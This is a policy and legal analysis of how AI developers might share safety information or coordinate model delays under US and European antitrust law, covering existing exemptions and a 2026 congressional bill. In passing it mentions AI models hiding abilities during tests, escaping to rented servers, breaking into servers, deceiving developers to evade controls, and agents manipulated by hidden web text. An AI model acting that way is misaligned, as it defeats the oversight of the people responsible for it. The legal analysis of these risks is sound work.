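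*Buist* appears to be at an early stage, with no ruling in the news by early December 2026. Law360 reports that the exemption AI companies have requested would cover a coordinated slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development, though he called stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable." He proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and described Anthropic's actions so far as voluntary and unilateral. Neither legislation nor unilateral action requires an agreement among rivals.

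## Existing ways to obtain antitrust protection for safety sharing

Companies in several dangerous industries already share safety reports, mostly without an antitrust exemption. The legal protection they do have mainly keeps the reports from the public, or from regulators who might punish the sender. Members of an AI clearinghouse would want that protection too, but they compete more directly than most of these companies do, so they would also need protection against Sherman Act claims. US law offers several partial forms of it.

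### Clearinghouses in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

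The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA's analysts remove names and generalize dates, times and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime, and a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system needs no antitrust protection because individuals report to the government and anyone can read the results.

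Since 2007, airlines themselves have given flight-recorder data and employees' safety reports to a later program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, receives the data, removes the airlines' names, and pools it. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches with the industry's, but cannot look up a competitor's. Federal law shields safety data that airlines volunteer to the FAA from public-records requests. That law does not change antitrust law, though landing records reveal very little about fares.

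The nuclear industry also learned from a failure to share a warning. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to alert other plants, but no alert had reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when they made the same mistake and part of the reactor core melted.

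US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and still fund it. It circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes, and it inspects and grades each plant about every two years. INPO relies more on keeping its reports inside the industry than on removing plants' names, and it shows chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep secret the reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. The operators had little reason to worry about antitrust law, because most of them sold power only in their own territories.

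Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) are closer to what AI developers would need. A 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set one up to exchange warnings about attacks. Banks, which compete with each other, formed theirs in 1999. Member companies fund most ISACs and oversee them through a board. A bank can submit a report anonymously, and a color code on each report shows how widely recipients may share it. The centers gained antitrust protection in stages, through business review letters, then a policy statement, and finally an act of Congress. In July 2025 the White House's AI action plan called for an ISAC for AI security threats.

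Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects banks or airlines. When thousands of banks report attacks, an unnamed victim could be almost any of them, but with five developers, a sentence about how a model phrases its refusals may be enough to identify its developer. The model clearinghouse should therefore assume that members will know whose failure they are reading about.

### Business review letters

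A company requests a business review letter by describing its plan to the Justice Department in writing. The department may ask for more documents and can decline to give an opinion. It answers only about proposed conduct, so the clearinghouse's members would have to ask before they started. It publishes the request and its reply. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded by utilities, asked the Justice Department about a program to exchange computer security information. Participants would discuss vulnerabilities and good practice, but not prices, purchasing or future products, and they would not recommend for or against particular suppliers' products. The department replied that it did not intend to challenge the program. It thought these limits were enough to prevent harm to competition, and that the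 exchange might help competition if it lowered the cost of security.

In 2014 CyberPoint, a security company, asked the department about TruSTAR, a platform where members would anonymously post details of attacks and ways to stop them. The department again had no objection, because the information was technical and CyberPoint had assured it that members would not share prices, costs or output.

Both letters approved an exchange system as a whole, so participants did not have to return to the department with each new warning. The five developers could ask for the same treatment and support their request with the table of report fields they drew up for their lawyers. The letters are less helpful for joint testing, because neither EPRI's participants nor CyberPoint's members planned to examine each other's unreleased products.

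The government can respond quickly when it wants to. In March 2020 the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, and the department soon issued letters clearing several joint efforts by medical suppliers. An article in ProMarket, an antitrust publication, cites those letters as evidence that a security coalition of AI companies could get a quick answer too. It suggests that the department limit the exchange to security risks and keep the coalition's best practices from becoming a barrier to other companies. One expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also favored such letters but asked for "prompt (!) responses," which suggests that companies rarely get them.

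A letter does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. The department can also change its mind, although according to its regulation on these letters, it has never brought a criminal case against a company that told it everything at the start. In court, the letter would help mainly as evidence that informed officials had reviewed the plan and found no harm.

### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

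In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC tried to reassure every industry that antitrust law is not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing," as quoted in Just Security. They reasoned that threat information is usually very technical. For example, a competitor can block malware by using its digital signature, but that signature does not include the victim's prices.

Companies don't have to apply to benefit from this statement. But it covers only cyber threats, it describes how two agencies intend to use their discretion, and it rests partly on general collaboration guidelines that they withdrew in 2024. Just Security points out that companies remained uncertain enough after 2014 that Congress legislated in 2015.

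### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act does bind private plaintiffs. The exemption, found in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, allows private entities to exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and to help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. The companies do not have to notify anyone. They must protect what they receive, and before sharing an indicator they must remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

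The U.S. Code's definition of a private entity includes nonprofits, so the model clearinghouse itself would qualify. The definition excludes foreign powers, so it could leave out a developer that a foreign government directs and controls. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with federal law.

How much this helps depends on what counts as a cyber threat. The Act defines a cyber threat roughly as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm the security of a system or its data. AI incidents range from those that easily fit this definition to those that hardly fit it.

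| What a member reports | Does the Act probably cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers tried to steal a model's weights | Yes | They attacked a computer system and the data on it |
| Hidden text on a web page made an AI agent send out passwords | Yes | The trick defeats a security control and exposes data |
| A model being tested broke into another company's servers | The method of attack, yes. The training that led to it, probably not | Other companies can block the method, but the training history is mostly about how the developer builds models |
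| A jailbreak produced instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
| A competitor copied a model through thousands of fake accounts | Arguable | The definition leaves out conduct that only violates consumer terms of service |
| A model hid its abilities during a test | Probably not | Nobody has attacked a system |

Lawyers and practitioners disagree about the middle of this table. Just Security argues that the Act, which Congress wrote for traditional cybersecurity, does not cover current AI risks. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he could make a good argument for stretching the existing definitions to cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should update them for threats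 such as distillation. A developer's lawyer would probably accept Daniel's argument for an ordinary break-in but hesitate to rely on it for a jailbreak.

The exemption may not cover everything in a report about a real cyberattack. The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* excludes price fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts, as well as exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists and "information regarding future competitive planning." A member could therefore warn the others that attackers had exploited its new agent, but the Act would not protect an added line about postponing the agent's launch. The exclusion of customer lists complicates sharing information about distillation, because the suspicious accounts belong to customers. Sharing a few network addresses that sent copied prompts should be safer than sharing every account that a system flagged.

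The Act may also not last. Congress set it to expire on September 30, 2025, and has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reports that the latest extension runs until December 11, 2026. The exemption was therefore still in force in early December, with only days left.

Thirty-five business groups asked for a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defense bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Only the House version of the bill contains one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, refuses to support a long renewal without new limits on government pressure over online speech, an objection unrelated to antitrust.

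If the Act expires, companies stay protected for what they have already shared, but they can't count on protection for what they share during the lapse unless Congress renews the Act retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed. A clearinghouse would therefore need a plan for a lapse, perhaps to send reports only to the government until Congress renews the Act.

The interruptions also provide limited evidence of how much antitrust protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. Companies that already share and have lawyers who know the program seem to continue. AI developers would be newcomers, so the uncertainty might affect them more.

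### The research-venture statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is probably the most useful law for joint testing. Congress passed the original version in 1984, when it feared that antitrust law was discouraging US companies from doing research together, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Act covers ventures that conduct experiments and systematic study, develop and test engineering techniques, or collect, exchange and analyze research information. It also mentions the testing of "models," although Congress had physical prototypes in mind.

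Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, never the per se rule, and must consider its effects on research and development as well as on existing products. This applies even if the members don't disclose the venture. If they file a notice, anyone who successfully sues over conduct the notice covers can recover actual damages, interest, costs and attorney's fees, but not triple damages. The same limit applies to similar claims under state law. A defendant can recover its own legal fees if a claim is frivolous or in bad faith.

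The members must send the notice to the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their written agreement. The notice names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives, and the government publishes a summary in the *Federal Register*. The members must file again when a member joins or leaves. Neither agency has to approve the venture, so filing is much quicker than waiting for a business review letter.

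Just Security objects that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving AI research, so the notification process will generally be unavailable. The objection is fair for two engineers who discover a common flaw and need to discuss it immediately. It is much less persuasive for the model clearinghouse, because five companies that fund a nonprofit and send it unreleased models will have a written agreement anyway. They could write that agreement broadly enough to cover the engineers' conversation.

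The Act has limits that the members could easily cross. Its definition of a venture leaves out:

- exchanges among competitors about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution that the research does not reasonably require
- most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products
- agreements that divide markets
- most restrictions on members' other research, unless the venture needs them to stop members from misusing confidential information

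The second exclusion matters most here. Under the Act's protection, the five could agree on a test for dangerous abilities, run it together and exchange the research results. If they also promised not to release a model that failed, that promise would fall outside the Act, and a court could judge it per se unlawful and award triple damages.

The 2004 amendment gives standards bodies similar protection if their procedures are fair and open, so a closed group of five developers probably would not qualify. If the clearinghouse opened its procedures, the limit on damages would protect the organization but not the companies whose employees took part and stood to gain. Had the amendment applied in the boiler-code case, the society could have asked to have its liability limited to single damages, while McDonnell & Miller would still have faced triple damages.

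### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the nearest modern counterpart to the CAB's approval of the airline talks. It allows the government to bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" for national defense. Those who follow the agreement have a defense to federal and state antitrust claims, including claims brought by private plaintiffs.

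The government has to begin the process. An official acting for the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparedness for it. The Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure, so AI-driven attacks on power grids or hospitals might qualify. Officials then oversee the meetings and keep a transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the head of the FTC and then find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years unless officials renew it.

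The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power during the pandemic for an agreement that let competing manufacturers and distributors coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and medical equipment under its supervision. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency, so the procedure is not fast even in a crisis. The Maritime Administration has long-standing agreements with shipping companies for moving military cargo.

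Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but the Act's termination clause exempts section 708, which authorizes voluntary agreements. That power is therefore permanent, unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Congress has to renew.

A company that relies on the defense must prove that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules, and it loses the defense if its purpose was to violate antitrust law. The model clearinghouse's members might obtain an agreement to exchange warnings about attacks on infrastructure, or to test models for the ability to carry out such attacks. Using section 708 for a delay would be harder to justify, because Congress designed it largely to increase supply and the members would be asking to restrict supply.

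### State-supervised conduct

A state can also authorize cooperation that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states could do this for AI companies' safety measures.

The state-action doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California program that kept part of the raisin crop off the ordinary market to raise prices. Growers helped design the program and voted on it, but the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid it, because the state had adopted and enforced it. The Court upheld the program even though California grew nearly all of the country's raisins and more than 90 percent of them went to other states or abroad. *Parker* is therefore a precedent for a single state approving a limit on output that affects the whole country.

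According to *General Exemptions and Immunities*, a legal reference work, a state can shield private companies from antitrust law only if it meets two conditions that the Supreme Court set in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Ass'n v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly expressed the restraint on competition as its own policy, and it must actively supervise the restraint. California failed the second condition because it required wine producers to set resale prices and enforced those prices, but no official checked whether they were reasonable.

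A state also cannot hand the supervision to the industry. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Safvati's *Public-Private Divide in Parker State-Action Immunity* explains that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a board controlled by active members of the market needs the same supervision as a private company. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, not just the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change them.

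Suppose California passed a law allowing frontier developers to agree on delays, and the clearinghouse voted on March 10 to hold all five members' models until September. For the agreement to have antitrust protection, a state official independent of the members would have to examine the test results and approve, change or reject the delay. Letting the delay take effect because no official objected would probably not be enough, since the Supreme Court rejected that kind of supervision for title-insurance rates in 1992. The state would need to employ people who understood the tests, and it would be competing for them with developers, who pay very well.

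This is the only available route with a Supreme Court precedent for holding products back. But it protects members mainly from federal antitrust law, so a Texas customer might still sue under Texas law. Congress could also overrule the arrangement by statute, and federal officials who want fewer state AI laws would have a reason to press for that.

### Reporting to state governments

Developers can report incidents to a government agency, which requires no agreement with their competitors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted an incident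 reporting requirement for frontier developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states' laws.

Competitors may learn little from these reports, however. California exempts them from public-records requests, which makes it easier for developers to be frank. The emergency office will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027, but only once a year, and the TWA crew would have needed United's warning within six weeks.

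SB 53 also covers much less than a clearinghouse would want to collect, and it leaves out many near misses. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if somebody is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has already materialized. The fourth category requires no injury, but it applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

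The five members could fill the gap by sending each other copies of their state reports. That exchange would be an ordinary agreement among competitors under Section 1, because the law requires them to report to California, not to each other. A state could help by having its staff remove the commercial details and send urgent warnings to every developer, much as NASA does for pilots.

### Matching the routes to the clearinghouse

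Evan Miller points out that the existing routes differ in protection and oversight. The table illustrates this by applying them to the model clearinghouse. "Possible" means that the route could cover the function if the relevant officials agreed.

| Route | Incident reports | Joint tests | Admission and access | Delaying a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Good precedents for technical reports | Possible | Possible, with written rules | Unlikely |
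| 2014 statement | Cyber threats only | No | No | No |
| 2015 Act, while in force | Cyber threats only | Only help with a cyber threat | No, and it excludes boycotts | No |
| Research-venture statute | Research information | Yes | Partly, for rules that the research needs | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possible | Possible | Possible | Doubtful |
| State-supervised conduct | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, with close supervision |
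| Reports to a state | To the state only | No | No | No |

The members could combine several of these options by filing a research-venture notice for the tests and research data, relying on the 2015 Act for warnings about attacks, and asking for a business review letter covering the remaining reports and the admission rules. This would not guarantee that they would win a lawsuit, but it would lower the potential damages and give their lawyers something definite to approve.

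The members should leave the power to recommend delays out of the notice and the request, and preferably out of the clearinghouse. If one request covered both delays and incident reports, the department might refuse to approve it because of the delays, and the members might lose a favorable answer on the incident reports, which probably deserve one. Asking separately would also make it clearer what the department objects to.

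### Limits abroad

All of these protections apply only under American law. The five developers also sell in Europe and Britain, whose competition authorities do not have to honor an American exemption and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

A US antitrust exemption does not necessarily protect companies from European competition law. In the 1980s, the European Commission fined wood-pulp producers from several countries for coordinating the prices they charged in Europe. Some of them belonged to a US export association that Congress had exempted from the Sherman Act. The producers challenged the Commission's jurisdiction, and in 1988 the European Court of Justice held that European law applied because they had carried out the alleged agreements by selling in Europe. The US exemption did not change this, because it allowed the association but did not require it. In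 1993 the court annulled most of the Commission's findings for lack of proof, but its ruling on jurisdiction stood.

The developers would therefore need to satisfy European law separately. An EU regulation automatically clears some joint research, and Felstead quotes its statement that such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. But it covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and Britain's version has the same threshold. The two largest members of the model clearinghouse together have 60 percent, so the developers would not get the automatic clearance available to a group with a smaller share. They could still argue that the benefits of joint testing outweigh the harm and that customers receive a fair share of those benefits, or ask the Commission for informal guidance.

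## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI safety work

Only the federal government can fill the largest gaps in the existing protection. The antitrust agencies can explain how they would treat joint safety work, and Congress can exempt it. AI developers and their supporters asked for both in 2026. Some wanted protection for sharing information about risks, and others wanted permission to slow development together. These requests were often treated as one in public debate.

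### The gap in federal guidance

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines explaining how they would analyze collaboration among competitors. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into a replacement. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reports that the agencies told companies to "review the relevant statutes and caselaw" in the meantime. This is easier for a company with Google's legal staff than for a startup.

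Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, devoted its May comment to collaboration on AI safety and security. Schnabel and Crane report in Just Security that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute also asked for guidance in this area, as did the pair's own Law Reform Institute. The Mercatus Center made an economic case for joint AI research, since no single company necessarily has every capability the work requires. But it favored ventures that come before commercialization and don't needlessly restrict competition afterward, which supports joint testing much better than a joint delay.

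The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that most of the harm from legal uncertainty goes unseen, because it occurs when companies narrow, postpone or abandon projects that nobody ever challenges. If so, the lack of prosecutions over AI safety work is weak evidence that antitrust law isn't hindering it. But the center's AI example, that the 2025 cross-evaluation covered only released models, comes from Felstead, and that limit could have other explanations.

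The agencies do not appear to have published a draft. Schnabel and Crane wrote on August 4 that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in mid-November.

### What the July bill would protect

On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would do more than guidance can. Two House members, Republican Bob Latta and Democrat George Whitesides, sponsored it there. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* borrows its structure from the 2015 cybersecurity law but covers different dangers. It lists six things that an AI system might do or suffer:

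- China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or an entity that one of them controls steals, distills, develops or uses it in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- It substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- It disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health.
- It substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down.
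- It improves AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- It is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Under the bill, companies would not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about these risks or by helping each other with software, hardware, data or staff. They would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, though the bill's definition of that term allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes. Recipients of information would also need reasonable internal controls to limit its other uses, so a safety team could not simply forward a competitor's report to the sales department.

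This would settle several questions that the 2015 law leaves open. It is doubtful that a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon counts as a cyber threat, but the bill's list clearly covers it. The bill also excludes fewer kinds of information. The 2015 law withholds protection from exchanges of customer lists and plans for future competition, while the bill names only prices and costs. Developers could therefore share the accounts behind a Chinese distillation campaign with more confidence. They could perhaps share a launch date too, if they could show that security required it.

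A separate provision would protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if the companies' sole purpose is to reduce the listed risks. Before starting, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for an answer or set an end date. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might not learn that the companies had agreed to hold back their products.

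### What the bill would leave exposed

Companies would have to prove that they met the conditions. A plaintiff could still sue, and a court would probably want to see internal messages before deciding what the companies' purpose was. The bill would therefore reduce companies' chance of losing a case more than the cost of defending one.

The purpose test could be hard to pass because Amodei had presented keeping a commercial advantage as a benefit of coordinated pacing. He may have meant only that coordination would let companies be cautious without hurting their business, but a plaintiff would call keeping that advantage a substantial second purpose.

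Whatever the motive, the bill's sharing provision does not permit price fixing, dividing markets, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the delay provision. That provision probably wouldn't protect price fixing anyway, since it covers only limits on AI, but whether it would protect boycotts is less clear. It doesn't say that companies may limit only their own models, so two developers with cloud businesses could argue that refusing to host an outsider's risky model limits its deployment. A court might well reject that argument, but the sponsors could prevent it by adding the words "their own."

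The attorney general could ask a court to stop an exempt agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. This power would be useful against companies that agreed to hold back a safeguard, as the carmakers allegedly held back pollution equipment. An attorney general who thought a pause would let Chinese developers catch up could try the same argument. But if the companies had proved their good faith and exclusive purpose, harm to customers would not be a ground for stopping them.

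### The bill and the model clearinghouse

Applied to the model clearinghouse's four functions, the bill would cover much of the dangerous material and little of the rest.

| Function | What the bill would protect | What would stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Reports about the six risks | Most reports of everyday harm, such as wrong medical advice or unfair hiring decisions |
| Safety evaluations | Joint tests for the six risks, including shared staff and equipment | Tests of general quality, such as how often a model makes up facts |
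| Admission and access | Nothing directly | A decision to turn away a competitor |
| Delaying a model | A delay that the members describe to the Justice Department beforehand | A delay without notice, or with a substantial commercial purpose |

Suppose a member's AI model tells patients to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. This is plainly an AI incident that other developers would want to check their own models for, but it doesn't involve a weapon, a loss of control or any other listed risk. The exemption therefore wouldn't cover the report, and the clearinghouse would have to share it under the ordinary rule of reason. The clearinghouse would probably win if anyone sued, because the report need not contain commercial details, but its lawyers would still have to sort protected reports from unprotected ones.

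Whether the bill would protect members who refuse to admit a company would depend on what counts as boycotting. The bill protects five members who exchange warnings among themselves, but a startup they refuse to admit would say that they are also boycotting it. The requirement for internal controls would give them a good reason to reject a company for poor security, but not for low prices alone.

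The bill would affect the joint delay most. In the earlier example, model A copied itself to a rented server and the five members agreed to hold all their models until September 1. Loss of control is on the list, so they could notify the Justice Department and start the delay at once. Member D, whose model never copied itself, would have to prove that it joined for safety reasons. If its emails showed that it wanted time over the summer to finish a rival product, it could lose the protection. The bill appears to judge each company's motives separately, so the other four might keep the protection.

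### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as essential and often uses to pass other measures. In June, Latta offered an earlier version of the proposal as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), apparently for the House's defense bill.

The June text gave the government more control than the July bill does. Companies planning a delay would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have removed the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July bill gives the FTC no role and requires the attorney general to prove the case in court. It also expressly protects the agreement to delay, while the June text protected exchanges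 of information and assistance for coordinating one. But the sponsors narrowed the definitions of some risks, for example by dropping harm to "national economic security" from the infrastructure risk.

The effort got further in the Senate for a time. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, before later negotiations. The exemption apparently did not survive those negotiations, since the headline describes only an attempt. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so supporters could in principle try again, but by then the politics had become much worse for them.

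### The case for a narrow law

Schnabel and Crane support the July bill mainly because they think developers face problems that none can solve alone. One of their examples is the government's voluntary review of new frontier models before release. An executive order asked developers to submit models for a 30-day review, although earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. A developer that gave the government the full 90 days would launch two months after competitors that gave only 30. Developers could avoid this by all agreeing to 90 days, but they would then be agreeing to delay their products.

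The other main example is distillation. Meserole testified that US models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that copying has helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. The pair want antitrust protection for delaying releases as well as for sharing information, because limiting early releases to trusted partners works only if the leading companies do it together.

They would welcome guidance as a first step, but it would not stop private lawsuits. They doubt that AI developers can wait as long as the cybersecurity industry did, when Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months after the agencies' 2014 statement. They think the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely." That seems fair for information sharing but optimistic for delays, which companies could begin without approval and without the public seeing the notice.

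Felstead treats the two requests separately. In a March Lawfare article, he suggested that Congress create safe harbors for safety collaboration or copy the 2015 exemption. In his June Lawfare article on pauses, he did not ask for a general exemption.

### The September backlash

The most visible request was the narrow waiver Amodei suggested in his September 12 essay on slowing AI development, seven weeks after Schiff and Banks introduced their bill. According to Law360, AI companies sought a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Permission to agree on a slower pace goes far beyond permission to discuss a dangerous test result, and critics mostly responded to the broader request.

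FTC Chairman Ferguson responded on September 15 at Georgetown University, saying "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He called this his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the companies' sincerity.

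The worry is reasonable, because regulation can burden small developers more than large ones, and an exemption would let the large ones compete less with each other. A company that got both could be protected from newcomers and established rivals. But asking for both doesn't prove bad faith. A company might want Congress to set a common safety standard, and permission to cooperate until Congress acts.

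Two Republican senators were blunter at a Judiciary Committee hearing the same day. Mark (2026) reposted Politico's account in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of trying to lock in a monopoly and said, "if you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't." Josh Hawley said he would never consent to an exemption that let "a small group of three or four" very powerful companies collude. The July bill has a Republican sponsor in each chamber, but opposition like this makes it hard to pass as an uncontroversial security measure.

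The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging," meaning building barriers against competitors. In April, however, it had promised to help companies "better coordinate" against distillation. The two positions are consistent if the administration objects to the slowdown but accepts sharing information about Chinese copying. They are harder to reconcile with the July bill, which would let developers fight copying by jointly limiting releases.

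Critics outside the government were also suspicious of the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse." They still propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already holding talks without an exemption, which gives their accusation some support. But *Buist v. Anthropic* shows that such talks carry a legal risk.

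### Why most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a panel of antitrust experts on agreements between competitors to slow or coordinate the rollout of new AI capabilities. It did not attribute individual answers. Almost none of the experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but agency guidance would help.

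Their reasons differed. One expert saw little point in adding special exceptions to the law and thought a standard-setting organization could deal with safety concerns under current rules. The same expert accepted that fear of lawsuits might discourage some useful cooperation. Another thought the developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives, and preferred that the government regulate AI in advance. A third warned that new technology could make a statute obsolete and that short-term politics could shape it, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance.

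That flexibility also makes guidance less dependable, because the agencies can easily withdraw it. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines and left companies without a replacement for two years. If five developers had built a reporting system around those guidelines, they would have lost their main source of reassurance while the system was running. A business review letter or policy statement would suit incident reports, which are probably already lawful, because the lawyers mostly need reassurance. It would help much less with a joint delay, which a court might find unlawful whatever the agencies had said.

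The panel's result is therefore little evidence of how its experts would view a law limited to information sharing, which the Chamber did not ask about. An expert could consistently oppose an exemption for slowing AI development and support one for warning competitors about a stolen model.

### Which objections apply to sharing and which to delay

The main objections carry very different weight once the requests are separate.

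| Objection | Sharing risk information | Slowing development together |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders want protection from newcomers (Ferguson and the administration) | Applies if newcomers cannot get the information | Applies mainly if newcomers have to slow down too |
| Powerful companies would collude (Hawley) | Limits on commercial information answer much of it | Applies directly, since they would agree to restrict output |
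| A worried company can stop on its own (Cruz) | Does not apply, because an exchange takes at least two companies | Applies, unless competitors would carry on regardless |
| Guidance is better than a statute (most of the Chamber's panel) | Fairly strong, though guidance does not bind private plaintiffs | Weaker, because guidance cannot make an unlawful delay lawful |

A pause that binds only the leading developers would help their challengers. If the top five stop for six months, a sixth that was six months behind may catch up. The pause would protect the leaders only if the challengers also had to stop, either because of a new regulation or because they could not get computing power. Ferguson's objection is therefore stronger than the general charge about newcomers, because he was criticizing the combination of regulation and exemption.

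A pause could hurt customers even if it helped newcomers. Customers would have fewer or weaker products to choose from, and the leaders would have less reason to cut prices during the pause. Hawley's objection covers that harm. The companies' best answer is that the pause would prevent something worse, but under *Professional Engineers*, an industry must take that argument to Congress.

The strength of Cruz's objection depends on whether competitors have equally dangerous models. A developer that believes its model is about to cause a disaster should hold it back whatever its competitors do, and no antitrust law prevents that. If four competitors have equally dangerous models, however, stopping alone removes only one of five threats. The developer might still be right to stop, but it would also have a reason to want an agreement with the others.

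Congress could accept these objections to a joint slowdown and still pass the sharing half of the July bill. Developers could then exchange warnings about weapons, loss of control and copying with little fear of a private lawsuit. They would still lack protection for the joint limits on releases that Schnabel and Crane want as a defense against distillation. If Congress wanted to allow those too, it could require the attorney general's approval instead of simple notice, require publication of at least a summary, and make each delay expire unless the government renewed it. Approval would take longer, a drawback in an emergency, but customers would have someone other than the companies deciding whether the delay was justified.
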